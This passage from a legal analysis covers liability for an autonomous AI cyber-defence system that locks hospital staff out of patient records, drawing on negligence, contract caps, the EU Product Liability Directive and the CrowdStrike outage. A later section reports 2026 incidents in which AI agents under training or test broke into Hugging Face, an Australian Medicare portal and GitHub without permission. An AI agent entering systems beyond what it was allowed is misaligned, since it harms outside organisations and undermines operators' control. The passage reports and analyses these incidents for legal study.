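The patient's care and lost income will cost €900,000. The hospital loses €2 million by diverting ambulances and cancelling operations while it checks its systems. The patient can claim in negligence or product liability. Because the hospital has lost only money, it will depend mainly on its contracts.

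### Negligence

In most countries, a patient who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, took less care than a reasonable organisation would have, and so caused the injury. The table shows what this patient might argue.

| Defendant | Possible carelessness | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | It let the system revoke the emergency account and kept no separate list of allergies | It relied on specialists |
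| Contractor | It took 40 minutes to reverse the lockout | The hospital had approved the settings, and the contract allowed an hour |
| Vendor | It never tested the system on a sudden rush of casualties | Its tests matched normal industry practice |
| Developer | It knew that its model often raised false alarms | It did not know that the vendor would let the model control hospital accounts |

The hospital is the easiest to sue because it plainly owes its patients a duty of care. That duty covers more than the work of doctors and nurses. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), the UK Supreme Court found a hospital trust in breach of its duty because a receptionist in its emergency department had given a man with a head injury a misleading waiting time. He left before anyone treated him and suffered permanent brain damage.

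An American judge, Learned Hand, proposed a well-known test of carelessness in 1947. It is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a read-only copy of every patient's allergies would cost the hospital €15,000 a year and prevent a 2% annual chance of an injury like this one. The expected benefit is 0.02 × €900,000 = €18,000, so the hospital should have kept a copy. German courts do not apply the formula as such, but they also compare the danger with the effort of avoiding it.

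P is hard to estimate for an autonomous system because vendors and armies have published few error rates. That does not excuse a hospital that never tried to estimate it. But a hospital that does try creates a document that the patient's lawyers can use against it, which gives managers a bad reason not to try.

German law gives the patient some help. If an injury results from a general treatment risk that the hospital could fully control, such as a faulty machine, the court presumes that the hospital made an error. The hospital might reply that nobody can fully control software that chooses its own responses, but this would be awkward to argue because the hospital chose to give the software control of its logins.

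The patient must also prove causation. In September 2020, ransomware disabled computers at Düsseldorf University Hospital, and an ambulance took a seriously ill woman to another city, where she died. Prosecutors investigated a possible negligent homicide but could not show that the delay had caused her death. A civil court may need less proof than a criminal one, and the patient in the lockout case has better evidence. The access logs show that staff were opening each casualty's record until 21:14, so without the lockout the doctor would probably have seen the allergy.

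Autonomy makes it harder to prove what went wrong inside the system. If a human analyst had revoked 60 accounts, a lawyer could question that analyst. A language model can generate an explanation, but it may not match what produced the decision, and the same input may give a different result. The patient therefore has a stronger case if it rests on decisions people made beforehand, such as leaving the emergency account within the system's reach. Good logs help with this, and a defendant that met evidence conditions like SecODD's could more easily show that it had taken care.

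If all four defendants took reasonable care, the patient gets nothing in negligence. This is the legal counterpart of the responsibility gap described earlier.

### Contract and its caps

To recover its €2 million, the hospital must prove that the contractor or vendor broke a promise and that this caused the loss. It must also overcome any clause that limits damages. Suppose the hospital pays the contractor €250,000 a year and the contract caps damages at one year's fees. If the cap applies, the hospital recovers only an eighth of its loss, even if it proves both breach and causation.

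Caps like this are common. Ilia Kolochenko, quoted by Security Management, said that most cybersecurity vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages, so a customer that wins in court may still spend more on lawyers than it receives. Some suppliers of AI agents exclude liability altogether. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent.

Autonomy can weaken the hospital's contract claim. If the vendor promised only that the software would work as described in its manual, and revoking accounts is one of the functions listed there, the vendor may have kept its promise. The vendor can also argue that the hospital approved the action envelope. A promise about results, such as that the system will never revoke the emergency account, would serve the hospital better. The hospital would then need to prove only that the account stopped working,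 without explaining why the model revoked it.

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin concludes that strong contract terms can allocate some of the risks of autonomous cyber-defence. They offer less protection against regulators' penalties, customers' claims and reputational damage. A cap on liability agreed between the companies also does not bind the patient, who never signed the contract.

### The EU's new product liability law

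A manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was not careless. The EU has applied this rule to ordinary goods since the 1980s, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. *Liability for defective products* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, resolves this by covering software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet.

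The directive applies to products first marketed or put into service from 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the EU corrected the original text, which had set the start a day later. If the hospital had installed its system in autumn 2026, the old rules would normally apply, unless a later update changed the system so much that it counted as a new product. An update that first allowed the system to revoke accounts might qualify if it created a danger that the vendor had not considered in its original risk assessment.

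Only people can claim, not organisations. The directive covers:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- destroyed or corrupted data that the owner does not use for work.

Lost profits and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give anyone a claim. The patient can seek the €900,000, plus compensation for pain and suffering where national law allows it. Under the directive, the hospital cannot recover its €2 million, and a patient whose operation was postponed without injury cannot claim compensation.

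The vendor is the obvious defendant because it made the system. The developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the fault lay in the vendor's design or instructions. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. But if the vendor had used free, open-source software supplied outside any business activity, the software's makers would not be liable, and the patient would have to claim from the vendor.

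The contractor provides a service, and the directive generally does not apply to services. The contractor could still count as a manufacturer if it sold the system under its own name or modified it substantially. Changing a confidence threshold within the range the vendor expected would probably not be a substantial modification. The hospital would normally be liable as a manufacturer only if it had developed the system for itself or substantially modified it.

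### Proving that the system was defective

The patient must prove the injury, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A defect is harder to establish in a defence system than in an exploding bottle. Every defence system sometimes acts on a false alarm, so one mistaken lockout does not prove a defect. The patient's stronger argument is that a safe system would have let doctors read records during an emergency.

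In some situations the court must presume a defect or a causal link, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | Application to the lockout |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor withheld evidence that it had to disclose | A defect | Useful if the vendor refuses to hand over logs or test results |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Few such rules clearly cover ordinary network defence |
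| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | A defect | Doubtful, because revoking accounts is one of the system's functions |
| The product was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | A causal link | There may be too few similar cases to establish what is typical |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two the patient struggles to prove | Probably the patient's best route |

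The last presumption was written with complex technology such as machine learning in mind. The patient has to argue that proof is excessively difficult and persuade the court that a defect was likely, but does not have to explain how the model works. Autonomy therefore makes this claim easier in one respect, because the complexity that hinders a negligence case can reduce the proof the patient needs.

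According to the directive's explanatory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The vendor therefore cannot avoid liability on the ground that nobody programmed the lockout. A warning in the manual does not make an unsafe product safe, and the contractual cap does not apply to the patient. Even if the hospital was also careless, the vendor owes the patient the full amount.

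The vendor's best remaining defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not the vendor's own. Barnes's tests in 2026 found language models acting against harmless targets, so a vendor would struggle to argue in 2027 that such mistakes were undiscoverable. The defence would be more likely to succeed for an unusual fault that appeared only when two products interacted.

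### Which countries have adopted it

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, another twelve countries had prepared drafts, and seven had taken early steps. It found no publicly known progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since adopted the directive too. Its parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Act applies from 9 December (insurance notice *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). At least four countries have therefore adopted the directive. Others may have done so since the summer, as the Netherlands and Slovakia were also aiming for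 the autumn. Northern Ireland must implement it too, although it is outside the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

The delays matter because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. If the same lockout happened in a country that had missed the deadline, the patient would have to rely on existing national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The patient might also be able to sue the state for missing the deadline.

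National laws will differ even among countries that adopt them on time. The law firm Covington (2025, survey updated August 2026) reports that Germany keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft omits it. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which could help patients there but might conflict with the directive.

### The CrowdStrike outage

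The best-documented case of security software causing widespread harm is the faulty CrowdStrike update mentioned earlier, which crashed about 8.5 million computers on 19 July 2024. The update caused Falcon, CrowdStrike's security program, to try to read a piece of data that was not there. The crashes did not result from Falcon misidentifying an attack or from any autonomous decision to shut the machines down.

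The insurance analytics company Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, with health care the hardest hit. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 American hospitals. CrowdStrike disputed the study because the researchers had not verified that the affected networks ran its software.

After the CrowdStrike outage, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, more than any other American airline. It put the cost at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to Australian Aviation's *Delta Air Lines to face class action over CrowdStrike outage* (2025). CrowdStrike disputed how much of this it had caused. It blamed Delta's old computer systems and said the airline had ignored offers of help. Fortune (2024) reported that the US transport department was investigating why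 Delta took longer to recover than its competitors.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, and CrowdStrike filed its own suit. Like the German hospital, Delta had lost money and had a contract with the supplier. ch-aviation reports that CrowdStrike argued Delta could not use negligence and similar claims to get around that contract. Delta therefore has good reason to allege gross negligence, since courts often refuse to apply a liability cap when a supplier has been extremely careless.

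The ruling of 16 May 2025 that let Delta's trespass claim go ahead also allowed its claim for gross negligence. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe noted Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*. At that stage she had to read the allegations in Delta's favour, so the ruling does not mean Delta proved them. She dismissed part of the fraud claim, and Delta had already withdrawn its claim for product liability.

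News reports disagreed about who had won. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* called the ruling a defeat for Delta, while FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reported that most of the suit could proceed. The second seems fairer because the surviving claims offer Delta its best chance of avoiding the contract's limits.

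No verdict or settlement in Delta's suit appears to be public, so the May 2025 ruling is the latest known. How much Delta could recover is also uncertain. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected at most "single-digit millions of dollars", according to Gizmodo. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of Delta's net loss.

Delta's passengers sued the airline over refunds, and in January 2026 a federal judge allowed them to revive some claims the court had previously dismissed (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). The German patient may likewise sue the hospital first, leaving the hospital to recover what it can from its suppliers.

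The CrowdStrike outage is only a partial guide to the hospital lockout. CrowdStrike's update crashed machines in the same way, so Delta can argue that one simple test would have revealed the fault. But the hospital's vendor might run many tests without including a coach crash. A court would have to decide which emergencies a careful vendor should have thought of. That is much harder than deciding whether a vendor tested an update at all.

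### AI agents that entered other organisations' systems

In 2026, AI agents in training or under test caused incidents through their own choices, entering computers that belonged to outsiders. None was a defence system, so these cases offer no evidence about how often defensive agents make mistakes. They do show what happens after an incident when the victim has no contract with the company responsible.

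OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that the agent had also breached other services (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face*). In August it published a report on the failures that led to the breach (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*). *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) then reported that related activity had begun in May, nearly two months before the main breach. The European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over breaches by their agents.

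**The Australian Medicare portal.** On 19 June an OpenAI agent breached a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. The agency's staff found the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made it public later that month.

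OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information. On 29 September it apologised for both the breach and its response, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of parliament in person. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review.

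Models from OpenAI and Anthropic accessed GitHub, a code-sharing site, without permission while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing them. The institute, a government body, disclosed this on 4 August. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* reports that the institute promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. The institute acknowledged that it had not explicitly told the models what they must not do on the internet. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, praised its response but said that OpenAI "not being arrested for illegal hacking" showed the company's power.

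There is no public sign that anyone paid compensation in any of the three cases, and the victims would have had difficulty claiming it. They were organisations, so the Product Liability Directive would not help them. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never marketed the product or put it into service, which could apply to a model still in training. The victims would have to prove carelessness, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

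These gaps have revived a European argument over AI liability law. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules.

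Kokalari's reply does not address the point about compensation. The AI Act does not give injured people a general right to damages. The Product Liability Directive offers more protection to a patient with brain damage, but it does not cover a company whose systems an experimental agent has entered.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a vendor must pay for harm even without proof that it was careless. The directive's explanatory text calls this the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. The vendor chose the design, profits from it and can spread the cost across all its customers. The patient could do nothing to prevent the lockout and cannot inspect the software. Strict liability also gives the vendor a reason to find new precautions, whereas negligence law mostly requires the usual ones.

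In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes strict criminal liability for users of AI agents where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers whose agents cause public harm. But punishment needs a stronger justification than compensation, so making a careful vendor pay a patient's medical bills is easier to defend than convicting it of a crime.

The main objection, as with war torts, is that strict liability may discourage useful defence. Suppose a wrong lockout causes €50,000 of harm on average and a missed attack €450,000. By the earlier rule for confidence thresholds, the system should act once its estimated probability of an attack reaches 50/(50 + 450), or 10%. If the law makes the vendor pay for every wrong lockout, but the vendor's contracts cap its liability for a missed attack at €50,000, the vendor's costs are lowest at a threshold of 50/(50 + 50), or 50%. The vendor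 would then prefer a system that lets through many attacks the hospital wants to stop.

The directive partly corrects this. A court judging whether a protective product is defective must consider whether it failed to protect, so a vendor may also have to pay if a missed attack injures a patient. The imbalance remains for financial losses, which make up most of the cost of many attacks.

### A safe harbour for careful deployers

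A safe harbour protects an organisation from some liability if it meets conditions set in advance. In 2018, for example, Ohio gave companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they followed a recognised cybersecurity standard. A similar law might protect a hospital that had tested its defence system, kept reliable logs and rehearsed how to reverse a lockout. Hospitals would know what they had to do, and cautious ones would be less afraid to use software that could stop attacks.

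However, the patient is just as badly injured whether or not the hospital followed the rules. A fixed list of conditions can also go out of date or encourage managers to collect certificates instead of looking for dangers. The hospital in this case could have met every condition above and still left its emergency account exposed.

A better version would protect the careful hospital but preserve the patient's claim against the vendor. The directive already bars national law from limiting a manufacturer's liability towards an injured person. But a patient who could not show that the system was defective, even under the easier rules of proof, would get nothing. A public compensation fund could pay such patients, and the directive allows countries to create one for people who cannot recover from anyone liable under it.

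### Compulsory insurance

Liability is of little use to the victim if the vendor is a small company that cannot pay €900,000. Countries already require drivers to carry insurance for this reason, and they could require the same of anyone who sells or runs an autonomous defence system. Insurers would have a reason to charge less for systems that keep an emergency account out of the software's reach.

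Insurance is difficult because one error can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a €1 million claim in a given year. It should pay an average of €10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will very rarely have more than 20 claims in a year. But if all the hospitals use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and €1 billion about once a century. The average is still €10 million a year, but an insurer that had set aside €20 million would go bankrupt when the hospitals failed.

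The CrowdStrike outage showed that this danger is real. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the losses it counted. Insurers also lack the error rates they need to set a fair price. Compulsory insurance therefore seems workable for isolated injuries, but very large failures that affect many users at once would probably need a government guarantee, like those that cover nuclear accidents in several countries.

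### The state as its own insurer

A government can often do without an insurer because it can pay for a rare, enormous loss through taxes or borrowing. It can therefore bear the cost of 1,000 simultaneous failures more easily than a small vendor can. But without an insurer to examine an army's software or raise the premium after an accident, a command may never have to pay for its mistakes from its own budget.

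A state can recreate some of that pressure. In England, public hospitals contribute to a state-run scheme that pays claims for clinical negligence, and each hospital's contribution depends partly on its record. An army could likewise charge each command for the harm its agents do. Since the command's money would also come from taxes, this would work only if the people in charge faced consequences for overspending.

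A state also sets the terms on which people can sue it. Suppose the lockout happened at an American veterans' hospital whose own staff ran the system. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, the patient could sue the United States for negligence but could not rely on strict liability. The Act also bars claims over decisions that involve policy judgement, which might include the decision to let the system revoke accounts. It would not bar a claim that staff ignored a fixed rule to restore emergency logins within ten minutes. The patient might therefore have a stronger claim over the delay in restoring access than over the decision that made the lockout possible.
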